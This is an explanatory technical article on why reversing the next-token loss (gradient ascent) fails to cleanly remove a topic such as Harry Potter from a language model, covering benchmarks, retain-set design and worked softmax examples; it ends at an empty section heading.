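# Why reversing the next-token loss does not cleanly remove a topic from a language model

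## Next-token training and the idea of running it backwards

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove selected material from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law prompted the early work, according to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026). When a person asks a company to delete a record, the company's model should then behave as if it had never been trained on that record. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, widened the problem. Companies train them on enormous collections of text, and the material to remove may be a whole subject instead of a single record. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, for example, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model that Meta had released.

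An obvious way to try to remove a topic from a language model is to run training backwards. Training on a text raises the probability that the model gives to that text, so training with the sign of the loss flipped should lower it.

### What training does to a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are its logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

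p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

The sentence "The dog barked at the cat" is adapted from an example that *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) uses to explain the process to lawyers. Suppose the vocabulary held only "cat", "chair" and "moon", and the model gave them logits of 4, 2 and 1 after "The dog barked at the". Softmax would convert these to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The next-token loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token and log is the natural logarithm. Here that token is "cat", so the loss is −log 0.84, or about 0.17. If the text had continued with "moon", the loss would have been about 3.17. The loss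 is zero only if the model gives the actual token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The same calculation happens at every position. For a passage of T tokens x(1), …, x(T), the total loss is

ℓ = −Σ log p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1))

At each position, the model receives the actual text up to that point, even if it would have written something different. A novel is therefore a long series of separate predictions, one for each token, and they all count equally in the loss.

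Training lowers this loss by gradient descent. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its logits, would raise the loss fastest. Each step moves the weights θ a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Llama 2 7B, the model Eldan and Russinovich worked on, has about seven billion weights, and they are not divided up by topic. The step for the dog sentence changes weights that also affect predictions about tax law and wizards. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build these models typically cannot tell where in the weights a given piece of information is stored.

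### Why anyone wants a novel removed

The main motive is copyright. Models can reproduce some books from what is stored in their weights, which researchers call memorization. In an extreme case, Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model, a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. The match was 99.2%, and most of the differences were formatting or American spelling. At step after step, the book's next token was far more probable than any alternative, as it was after the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs".

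Models do not reproduce most books like this. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was also in the training data, yet the same procedure produced only plausible new prose with a few of Kadrey's characters in it. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured 200 books across a range of downloadable models and found that memorization varied enormously by book and by model. Commercial systems also reproduce some books much more fully than others. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 with plain requests to continue the text, but most of its experiments on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Harry Potter is therefore unusually hard to remove, and results on it may be worse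 than results on a book that few people quote.

The law is unsettled. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some American cases, and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. On that view, a company could infringe by making or copying the weights, even if no user ever asked for the work. Changing the weights might solve this problem, but filtering the model's outputs would not. The $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a class of authors, which a judge approved in July 2026, covers past copying of listed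 books and leaves claims over AI outputs open, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026).

Eldan and Russinovich wanted the model to stop copying text verbatim and also to lose its knowledge of the characters, the plot and the links between them. This is a bigger task for any method, because a model that can no longer recite a chapter may still answer questions about what happens in it.

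### What would count as success

Two collections of text define the task. The forget set holds the text or questions whose content the model should lose, and the retain set holds those on which it should behave as before. Eldan and Russinovich's forget set was the novels, about 2.1 million tokens, plus another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them.

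The usual standard for perfect unlearning is a model retrained from scratch on all the training data except the forget set. It could still use English, and its training data would still include other books with boys named Harry. It would lack only what can be learned from the forget set alone. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) note in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* that retraining gives the desired behaviour by definition, which is why it is the standard.

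Retraining also takes far too much computation to be a practical method. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) paper reports 184,320 GPU-hours for training the 7B model, the smallest in the family. That is about 21 years on a single chip, or a little over a week on a thousand of them. Newer models take more computation. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) gives a figure of 5.0 million GPU-hours for Llama 4 Scout, on a later generation of chip. A developer would have to repeat the training for every deletion request. By contrast, the fine-tuning, or further training, in Eldan and Russinovich's method took about one GPU-hour. Developers can reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting the data among several sub-models and rebuilding only the affected ones, but Lizzo and Heck judge this rarely practical for modern language models, since the developer must plan for it before training starts.

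Because retraining is so expensive, researchers usually have no retrained model to compare directly with an unlearned one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a small artificial task. The researchers invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with GPT-4's help, and fine-tuned existing models on this material. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Because the models learn the invented facts only during a short fine-tuning run, the researchers can repeat that run without the forget set to get a true reference model. This method is impractical for Harry Potter because the books, and a great deal of writing about them, are mixed into the original training data.

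### Flipping the sign

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed the simplest possible alternative to retraining. They kept the next-token loss and maximised it on the text to be forgotten. If L(forget) is the average next-token loss on the forget set, ordinary training minimises L(forget), and unlearning minimises the reversed loss:

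L(reversed) = −L(forget)

Since the ordinary loss is −log p, the reversed loss is the average of log p, and the model now pays a penalty for giving the actual next token a high probability. The weight update changes in one sign:

θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(θ)

The method is also commonly called gradient ascent. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) give the intuition that ascent reverts the change descent made during training. They also liked the method because it needs only examples of what the model should not produce and takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, and because they expected large models to have enough capacity to tolerate such a blunt operation.

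Gradient ascent nearly undoes a descent step if it comes immediately afterwards. For example, if a model has one weight, w, and a loss of w²/2, the gradient equals w. With a learning rate of 0.1, a descent step takes the weight from 1 to 0.9, and an ascent step then takes it back to 0.99. It falls slightly short because ascent uses the gradient at the new position, while an exact reversal would need the gradient at the old one. If training on other text has meanwhile moved the weight to 0.2, ascent adds only 0.02, instead of the 0.1 that the original step subtracted. A real model is trained on the Harry Potter books in scattered pieces over many thousands of steps, and later steps build on earlier ones. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the method's critical assumption is that local updates can reverse the forget set's influence. These updates push the weights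 in one of many directions that make the forget set less probable now, which is generally not back along the path that training took.

The method may still work in practice, and the first results were encouraging. Jang and colleagues used it on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, targeting 200-token passages known to be fairly easy to extract. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. Scores on nine standard language benchmarks and four dialogue tasks fell little or not at all, and some rose. But forgetting many passages at once substantially damaged the models, and forgetting them in successive chunks worked better. The targets were also specific strings of text, whereas Eldan and Russinovich wanted the model to lose a whole topic, however it was worded. Their forget set is as long as roughly 15,000 of Jang's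 passages.

A natural precaution is to train on the retain set at the same time. Maini and colleagues, who credit the idea to work by Liu and others in 2022, write the combined objective as

L(GradDiff) = −L(forget) + L(retain)

The name is short for gradient difference. The second part, the retain term, is an ordinary next-token loss on the retain set, so each update lowers the probability of the forget set while keeping the probability of the retain set high. The researchers draw one random retain example for every forget example, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the size of the forget set. Di Gennaro and colleagues give a more general form, with a coefficient on the retain term that sets how much weight protecting the retain set gets relative to removing the forget set.

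### Where the doubt about Harry Potter comes from

Eldan and Russinovich describe reversing the loss as one of the first ideas that may come to mind, and they dismiss it in a few lines. They write that in their setting it "does not seem to yield promising results", though they acknowledge that Jang and colleagues had shown it to work for some privacy problems. They support their conclusion with two example sentences, one in which a character introduces himself and one that names Harry's two best friends. They then present their own method, which trains the model towards plausible alternatives to the book's words.

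The examples illustrate well what could go wrong, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives a benchmark score, a learning rate or a number of steps for the reversed loss. The passage reports only that the two researchers tried the method and moved on, so a reader cannot tell how hard they tried it or how it failed. Later researchers have measured its effects, and their work bears on four possible explanations.

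First, most tokens in a novel are predictable from a knowledge of English, and the reversed loss penalises those predictions too. Second, as Di Gennaro and colleagues observe, such an objective specifies what should become less likely but not what the model should do instead. Third, the plain reversed loss has no minimum, which *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) sets out formally, so training can go on lowering it forever. Finally, knowledge of the topic may share weights with knowledge that ought to stay, which Maini and colleagues call knowledge entanglement, so even a well-aimed update could damage both.

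## Deciding which questions the model must lose and which it must keep

Whether a reversed loss has damaged the wrong knowledge depends on which knowledge it was supposed to remove. The request "make the model forget Harry Potter" leaves open, for example, whether the model should still know that J. K. Rowling is a novelist, or what the word "Muggle" means, which ordinary English dictionaries now explain. Researchers have chosen differently, and some of their results look better or worse depending on the choice.

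### Wording, facts and theme

The narrowest target is the wording of the Harry Potter novels. The *MUSE* benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests for it by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing the model's continuation with the book. It scores the match with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

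The facts of the story are a wider target, which Lee and colleagues test with questions and short answers. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the seven novels as 1,862 entities joined by 4,122 relations, so a few hundred questions can test only a sample of the facts. Facts and wording also overlap. One of Lee and colleagues' sample questions is about what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the answer is a line of her dialogue.

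The broadest goal is to remove every trace of the topic. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, call this domain-level forgetting and contrast it with removing single statements, such as a character's age. They also distinguish a real forget set, which holds only passages from the training data, from an ideal one, which adds every paraphrase of those passages and whatever follows from them. For a series this famous, the ideal set has no clear boundary, because film reviews, theme-park brochures and jokes about the Sorting Hat all contain parts of the story.

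Lee and colleagues also test privacy by checking whether an outsider can tell from the model's probabilities that the books were in its training data. This matters more for medical records than for Harry Potter, since few people would be surprised to learn that a language model was trained on those novels.

Eldan and Russinovich's task includes removing the facts, so a question set for it has to test whether the model has lost them and whether it has also lost things that merely resemble them.

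### Two standards of success

One standard is to match a retrained model, and the other is to remove the knowledge as fully as possible. The two can call for quite different scores. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on the novels scored 59.4 out of 100 on questions about them, and a model that had never read them scored 28.9. The second model had read a fan wiki about the series, which probably supplied some of the answers, and the scoring metric, ROUGE-L, gives partial credit for wrong answers that share words with the right one. A method that brings the score down to zero has removed more than leaving out the novels would have, which is too much by the first standard but ideal by the second.

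The right standard depends on why the knowledge has to be removed. If the complaint is that a company used certain books without permission, it seems the author can ask only for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them. If the knowledge is dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, the model should lose it even if it could have learned it elsewhere. Harry Potter falls between these cases. A model retrained without the novels, but with the newspapers and film reviews of the last 25 years, would still know what Hogwarts is, so anyone who wants the characters gone wants more than that retraining would achieve.

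The two standards also differ on what the model should say when someone asks about the topic. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark, point out that a retrained model might make something up. A stock reply such as "I don't know" avoids this, but it doesn't match a retrained model, and it may reveal what the developer removed. They leave the question open. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the first standard with a model trained so that its Harry Potter knowledge sits in a component that can be switched off. Given the start of the first novel's opening sentence, about the Dursleys of Privet Drive, the full model mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime. With the component off, it wrote fluently about a meeting of a colleges' association in Massachusetts, and its scores matched those of a retrained model.

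The questions the model must keep are much less contentious. Under either standard, the model should still answer them about as well as before.

### A small Harry Potter question set

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents the most careful scheme for such a set, called SUITE. It tests for under-forgetting, where the knowledge comes back when someone words the question differently, and over-forgetting, where the model has lost things outside the topic. SUITE covers real events and people, but its categories also apply easily to Harry Potter. The forget questions in this table all test one fact, the name of Harry's owl.

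| Side | Kind | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Direct | What is the name of Harry Potter's owl? | Hedwig |
| Forget | Reverse | Which fictional schoolboy has an owl called Hedwig? | Harry Potter |
| Forget | Indirect | What is the owl called in J. K. Rowling's first novel? | Hedwig |
| Keep | Shared word | Which Shakespeare play has a character called Hermione? | *The Winter's Tale* |
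| Keep | Same form | What is the name of Tintin's dog? | Snowy |
| Keep | Nearby | What is the lion called in the Narnia books? | Aslan |
| Keep | Nearby | Under what pen name does J. K. Rowling write crime novels? | Robert Galbraith |
| Keep | General | In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 |

The reverse question is included because a model might stop producing "Hedwig" after "Harry Potter" but still connect the two when the owl's name comes first. The indirect question leaves out the name of the series, so the model must identify the novel before it can answer. Likewise, *GONE* (2026) argues that a model that has forgotten Einstein's Nobel Prize should also fail when asked which physicist who developed relativity won one. Some indirect questions have answers that no list of forbidden names would catch. For example, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes a question about what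 Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common, and the answer is that they are owls.

On the keep side, the Shakespeare question tests whether the model now reacts to the name "Hermione" in any setting, and the Tintin question tests whether it reacts to the sentence pattern. Capitalization can also affect the answers, so it would be sensible to ask both what a potter makes and who wrote *The Tale of Peter Rabbit* (Beatrix Potter). In one of Peleg and colleagues' tests, a model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the topic, produced gibberish for all ten harmless questions containing "Challenger". It gave plausible answers to the same questions with a small "c".

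Questions about other named people and things also belong on the keep side. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after the removal of Harry Potter. After the removal, the model completed sentences about unrelated named entities more vaguely and less accurately, while its responses to two other kinds of prompt barely changed. General trivia questions alone might not have revealed this effect, which was mild, with a maximum score of 0.644 on a scale where 0.5 means no detectable difference and 1 means a complete difference.

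A few rules from SUITE make the scores easier to trust. Training and test questions should have different wording, preferably from different writers, so that the model can't pass by learning a style. Peleg and colleagues used one language model to reword the training questions and another to reword the test questions, and they kept the indirect questions out of training. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model doesn't give it in response to any of the test wordings. It also helps to ask the original model every question first, because a question it already gets wrong can't show forgetting or damage.

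### Questions that belong on both sides

Some questions don't fit the table because they belong on the keep side while one of their correct answers belongs on the forget side. "Name some famous fictional schools" is a harmless request, but the original model would probably include Hogwarts in its list. A model trained on data with no mention of the series would name others, such as Malory Towers or St Trinian's. The question therefore needs two scores, one for whether the model names schools that appear in fiction and one for whether it names Hogwarts. A refusal fails the first. Whether "Hogwarts" fails the second depends on the standard of success, because if only the novels were removed before retraining, the name would still appear in many other places in the training data.

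Real people connected with the series pose a similar problem. The model should still be able to identify Emma Watson, but her best-known role is a fact about Harry Potter. Two of SUITE's four topics have this overlap by design. The model must lose Steve Jobs's medical history in one and Britney Spears's conservatorship in the other, but keep the rest of its information about each person.

Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions that mix Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand show the corrupting influence of power. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, once for leaving out Harry Potter and once for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. Across five unlearning methods, more than 80% of the answers scored below 3 for *The Lord of the Rings*. This may overstate the damage, because Hu and colleagues give no scores for the original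 model, whose own answer to the ring question claims that the One Ring is not a physical object. They also say it is unclear what a good answer would look like. In the example from plain reversal, the model kept repeating the question, and this scored 5 for forgetting and 1 for retaining. Any test that scores only forgetting will give gibberish like this a high score.

It seems best to settle such cases in writing before training starts, and to report any unsettled ones separately from the main score.

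### A coarse retain set

SUITE also gives evidence on how much the choice of training questions matters. Each topic has 25 facts, and each question comes in 15 rewordings. The main topic in the experiments is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The direct question about timing is how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and the same-form question on the keep side is how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. The nearby questions span 16 levels of distance, from other facts about the same shuttle to quite different accidents and missions. The model never trains on the five most distant levels, so these test whether protection spreads beyond the training questions.

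Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with GradDiff, which adds a retain term to the reversed loss. They used a coarser question set modelled on an earlier benchmark. Its forget side had only direct questions, and its retain side had only questions about fairly close topics, such as other space missions. They then tested the trained model on the full range of SUITE questions.

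| Retain questions | Original model | After GradDiff on the coarse set |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word | 70% | 42% |
| Same sentence form | 36% | 6% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 64% |
| Other facts about the shuttle Challenger | 44% | 0% |
| More distant topics | 47.6% | 18.8% |
| Average over all retain questions | 51.1% | 23.8% |

Some of these categories are small. The shared-word test, for instance, appears to have about 50 questions, so a difference of a few points would mean little, but a fall of 28 points is large enough to matter.

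The usual tests would have missed most of this damage. The earlier benchmark tests retained knowledge with reworded training questions, on which the model's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 44.9%. On new questions about the same topics, accuracy fell from 36% to 13.6%. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, it fell only from 58.0% to 56.8%. This may be partly because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. *RA²* (2026) describes the same gap in models that have unlearned hazardous knowledge. Some keep their MMLU scores but fail the same harmless task when the prompt is closer to the removed subject.

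One of the shared-word questions asks which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answered L. After GradDiff, the model's answer began with S and continued with confused statements about first, fourth and fifth letters. The question requires no knowledge of the disaster, but "Challenger" had appeared only in the forget set, so training had never penalised the model for treating the word itself as the thing to avoid. The damage was uneven. The GradDiff model still correctly named Dodge as the maker of the Challenger car, but gave a nonsensical answer about the ship that gave Challenger Deep its name.

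### A finer retain set

Peleg and colleagues then trained on SUITE's training questions, which include reverse questions to forget and questions to keep from all the categories in the table above. After GradDiff, 4% of the forget facts remained in the model, compared with 16% with the coarse set. Average accuracy on the retain questions was 45.2%, compared with 23.8% with the coarse set and 51.1% before unlearning. This is the strongest evidence so far that better data can make a reversed loss with a retain term work.

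The better result may not be due entirely to the data, because the researchers tuned the two runs separately. The coarse run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and gave the forget and retain terms equal weight. The finer run used a tenth of that learning rate and gave the retain term double weight. Part of the benefit of a good question set could therefore be indirect, because it lets the developer see over-forgetting and choose gentler settings.

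Those settings strongly affected the results. With the finer data and the two terms weighted equally, the model lost all the forget facts, but retain accuracy fell to 41.4%. With the retain term weighted five times as heavily, retain accuracy was 47.4%, but 60% of the forget facts remained. Peleg and colleagues also pair each retain question with a forget question in the same format, so that format does not distinguish the two sets. Without pairing, GradDiff left 40% of the forget facts in place, with retain accuracy at 46.2%.

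It is also unclear which part of the finer set matters most. Peleg and colleagues tested this only with their own method, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse. Leaving out the same-form questions lowered its retain accuracy by about two points, while leaving out the shared-word questions changed little. The researchers suggest that the nearby questions already served the same purpose as the shared-word ones, since many of them mention the shuttle Challenger. For Harry Potter, this would mean that "Hermione" and "Potter" need to appear somewhere in the questions the model must keep, though perhaps not in questions written specially to include them.

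Finer data helped GradDiff less when several topics had to be removed. After the researchers used GradDiff to remove all four SUITE topics one after another, Llama still retained 38% of the facts, and 84% of its answers to forget questions were gibberish. A second small model, Ministral 3 3B, retained only 6% of the facts, but 94% of its answers were gibberish and its average accuracy on retain questions fell from 53.1% to 39.9%. Finer data trained the models to change their answers more selectively, but it did not give GradDiff a target for the changed answers.

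None of these results covers plain reversal. The ten methods Peleg and colleagues compared did not include the reversed loss without a retain term. Without that term, there is also no obvious way to use the finer keep questions in training.

### Two questions in one prompt

Hu and colleagues tested plain reversal on Harry Potter. They took Llama 2 7B, the base of the model that Eldan and Russinovich used, and reversed the loss on fan conversations and trivia about the series. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 200 Harry Potter questions and added 1,000 questions about ten other fiction series. They then joined each Harry Potter question to one of the others in a single prompt. One prompt combines a question about what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised with one about the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*.

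They measured how much of the original model's answer to the unrelated question survived, using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. After plain reversal, the overlap was 0.31 when they asked the unrelated question alone and 0.14 when they joined it to a Harry Potter question. The model's response to the Harry Potter question seems to have spoiled its answer to the unrelated one. But there is no figure for the original model on joined questions. It too might have written less about the unrelated question when it had two to answer, so some of the drop may not be due to unlearning.

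A less prominent result may be more worrying: after plain reversal, the overlap with the original model's answers was 0.29 on the Harry Potter questions, almost the same as the 0.31 on unrelated fiction. The measure is crude, since it compares only the words and ignores whether either answer is correct. Still, a well-targeted method should reduce the overlap clearly more on Harry Potter than on unrelated fiction.

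Hu and colleagues found that simple gradient ascent did surprisingly well, often matching or beating more recent methods, including NPO, which limits how far the reversed loss can push the model. On joined Harry Potter questions, gradient ascent scored 0.142 and NPO 0.151. On joined questions from a benchmark about famous people, gradient ascent scored higher, at 0.092 against 0.053. All of these scores are low, so the result reflects the weakness of the newer methods more than the strength of gradient ascent. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the two methods again roughly tied (0.056 for gradient ascent and 0.057 for NPO), but gradient ascent answered joined questions with text to which the original model would have assigned extremely low probability.

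In another test, they put words from the forget set into the wrong options of MMLU questions. After plain reversal on Harry Potter, accuracy was 28.1% without the inserted words and 27.8% with them. This small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because guessing among four options gives 25% and accuracy could not fall much further. A different method, SCRUB, left the same model at 36.8% without the inserted words, which suggests that reversal had already done considerable damage to general knowledge. On two other benchmarks, the inserted words raised accuracy slightly after plain reversal. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give those words low probability, which made the wrong options easier to reject.

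### Forgetting the novels but keeping the fan wiki

The line is hardest to draw when the questions the model must lose and the ones it must keep are about the same topic. In MUSE-Books, part of Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. The researchers started from a 7B model that had not read the novels, then fine-tuned one copy on both collections and another on the wiki alone. The second copy serves as a true retrained model, as in Maini and colleagues' experiment with invented authors.

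Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, reran the benchmark. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Copying from the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the fan wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.56 | 58.32 | 67.01 |
| Plain reversal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Retrained model | 14.30 | 28.90 | 74.50 |

The original experiment gave similar results, with retained knowledge at 0.0 after plain reversal and 10.7 after GradDiff. GradDiff preserved almost none of the knowledge, even though its retain term trained the model on the same wiki it was supposed to protect.

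Eldan and Russinovich put encyclopedia-style entries about Harry Potter in their forget set, but MUSE-Books puts a Harry Potter encyclopedia in its retain set. A model that could no longer answer questions from the fan wiki would be a failure for Lee and colleagues and close to a success for Eldan and Russinovich. So the zeros in the last column don't prove that the model had lost anything outside the series. Scores of exactly 0.00 do look like wider damage, though. Even a wrong answer in fluent English usually shares a word or two with the right one, and the model that was never trained on the novels scored 28.90 on questions about them, so the zeros suggest that the unlearned model was hardly producing usable answers at all.

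Plain reversal also failed the privacy check, although it scored zero for wording and facts. The retrained model scores 0 on this check, and Lee and colleagues accept any score from −5 to 5. The model after plain reversal scored −25, which means its probabilities still gave some sign that the novels had been in its training data.

The settings may have made the outcome worse. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every fine-tuning method, twenty times the rate that Peleg and colleagues later chose for GradDiff, though the models and data differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Lee and colleagues ended each run after the first pass over the data that left retained knowledge below the retrained model's score. On the novels, the starting model was already below that score, so the rule as written would stop plain reversal after one pass, which was apparently enough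 to take retained knowledge from 66.9 to zero. GradDiff might have kept more of the wiki with gentler settings.

Xu and colleagues replaced the forget set, the Harry Potter novels, with more varied text generated by the model itself. The model worked from its own lists of characters and concepts, and from prompts designed to draw out deeply memorised material. The new set was about half the size of the novels. When they added a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set, retained knowledge was 20.71 with the new forget set and 11.98 with the novels. Some of that gain may come from training on less text. Without the penalty, reversing the loss left retained knowledge at 0.00 with either forget set.

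## What one reversed step does to a prediction

The effect of one reversed step on one prediction is simple enough to calculate by hand. The calculation helps explain why a well-known fact can survive many reversed steps, and why another fact from the same books may replace it.

### The change in each logit

Suppose the actual next token is y. By the softmax formula, its log-probability is

log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(u))

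The reversed loss at this position is log p(y), which a training step lowers. A small increase in z(y) raises the first term by the full amount and the subtracted term by a fraction p(y) of it, so the gradient with respect to z(y) is 1 − p(y). Any other logit z(v) appears only in the subtracted term, so its gradient is −p(v). A step of size η against the gradient therefore makes these changes:

- z(y) falls by η(1 − p(y)).
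- z(v) rises by ηp(v), for every other token v.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that reversal can succeed either by lowering the target's logit or by raising the others. A step on the logits themselves does both equally. The rises in the other logits add up to the fall in the target's, because the other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − p(y).

A reversed step lowers the actual token's logit least when the model gives that token a high probability. At a probability of 0.999 the logit falls by only 0.001η, while at 0.01 it falls by 0.99η. Ordinary training scales its updates by the same factor, which is useful there because a model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts well. With the sign flipped, memorized passages barely change, and most of the change is to tokens the model would rarely have produced anyway. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a different loss, argues that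 unlearning needs the opposite pattern, with a strong correction for confident predictions and a weak one for tokens that are already unlikely.

The push against a token also does not fade once the model has stopped predicting it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the paper that introduced NPO, points out that the gradient keeps a constant size on examples the model has already unlearned. This matters most in long runs, where it contributes to collapse.

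The step also raises each alternative token's logit in proportion to the token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same result for reinforcement learning when training lowers the probability of answers that scored badly.

### Ron and Hermione

In Eldan and Russinovich's example, "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___", their starting model gave almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". They predicted that if the next word in the forget set was "Ron", a reversed loss would slowly lower its probability, and the most likely token would then "simply switch" to "Hermione".

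Suppose the model assigns probability 0.90 to Ron, 0.09 to Hermione and 0.01 to everything else, treated as a single token. With η = 1, one reversed step lowers Ron's logit by 0.10 and raises Hermione's by 0.09 and the rest's by 0.01. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives about 0.814, 0.098 and 0.010. Dividing by their total, 0.923, gives new probabilities of 0.882, 0.107 and 0.011, so about 95% of the probability Ron lost went to Hermione.

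Repeating the step gives this sequence:

| Steps | Ron | Hermione | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 0.163 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.543 | 0.437 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.331 | 0.651 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 0.118 | 0.869 | 0.013 |
| 9 | 0.023 | 0.971 | 0.006 |

After nine steps the model gives Hermione a higher probability than it ever gave Ron, and everything else is less likely than at the start. This is worse than removing Ron and keeping the remaining tokens in proportion, which would give Hermione 0.90 and everything else 0.10. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) approximate an alternative's new probability by dividing its old one by 1 − p(y), which assumes that those proportions stay the same. Repeated reversed steps change them in Hermione's favour. Zhai and colleagues also observe that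 lowering one token's probability does not guarantee that the model becomes less certain overall, and here it becomes more certain.

Penalising the sentences in the novels where "Hermione" comes next may not correct this. Suppose training penalises each name once in this position, with both updates computed from the original probabilities. Ron's logit falls by 0.10 from its own penalty and rises by 0.90 from Hermione's, a net gain of 0.80. Hermione's logit falls by 0.91 and rises by 0.09, a net loss of 0.82. Ron's probability rises from 0.90 to about 0.98, because the fastest way to lower the sum of the two log-probabilities is to push down the name that was already less likely. Real text rarely repeats a context exactly, but similar contexts could have a weaker version of the same effect.

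Reversal works better when the model's second most likely token is an ordinary word. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", Eldan and Russinovich report that their starting model gave "magic" a probability of 0.22 and "at" 0.17. One reversed step on "magic" with η = 1 would cut it to about 0.11 and raise "at" to about 0.21, making "at" the most likely token. A step of the same size barely lowered the probability of "Ron" because it started much higher. The new top token is harmless, although it could still lead to "at Hogwarts". Whether the replacement belongs to the topic depends on how the model already ranks the alternatives, and the reversed loss does not depend on that ranking.

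### How many steps it takes

A two-word vocabulary gives a simple formula. If only Ron and Hermione are possible and Ron's logit is higher by d, Ron's probability is p = e^d/(1 + e^d). A step with η = 1 lowers Ron's logit by 1 − p and raises Hermione's by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by 2(1 − p), or 2/(1 + e^d). Treated as a continuous process, this closes the gap in

t = (d + e^d − 1)/2

steps.

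| Ron's starting probability | Initial gap d | Steps until Hermione draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | about 5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | about 51 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | about 502 |

Each extra nine in the starting probability multiplies the number of steps by about ten. (The earlier example took seven steps because whole steps are coarser than the continuous approximation and Hermione started slightly further behind.) Once the two names are equally likely, Ron's probability falls quickly. By the same formula, it takes 51 steps to fall from 0.99 to 0.5 but only about three more to reach 0.01.

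It is hard to choose how many steps to run, because the number needed depends heavily on the token's starting probability. A developer who watches only the model's top answer would see no change for a long time and then a sudden switch. A run of 502 steps is long enough to dislodge a fact that starts at a probability of 0.999. But a token that starts at 0.9 almost disappears within ten steps, and the same run would keep pushing it down at nearly full strength for more than 490 steps after that.

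Zhai and colleagues' results are consistent with reversal starting slowly. They used plain reversal to remove 5% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama 2 7B, training for ten passes over the data. The reversed model's exact memorization score fell only from 0.999 to 0.922, compared with 0.667 for a retrained model. The reversed model's general usefulness score fell from 0.628 to 0.558, so it was damaged before it had forgotten much. This evidence is only suggestive, because the learning rate they selected may have been too low for plain reversal to do more.

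### Free logits and shared weights

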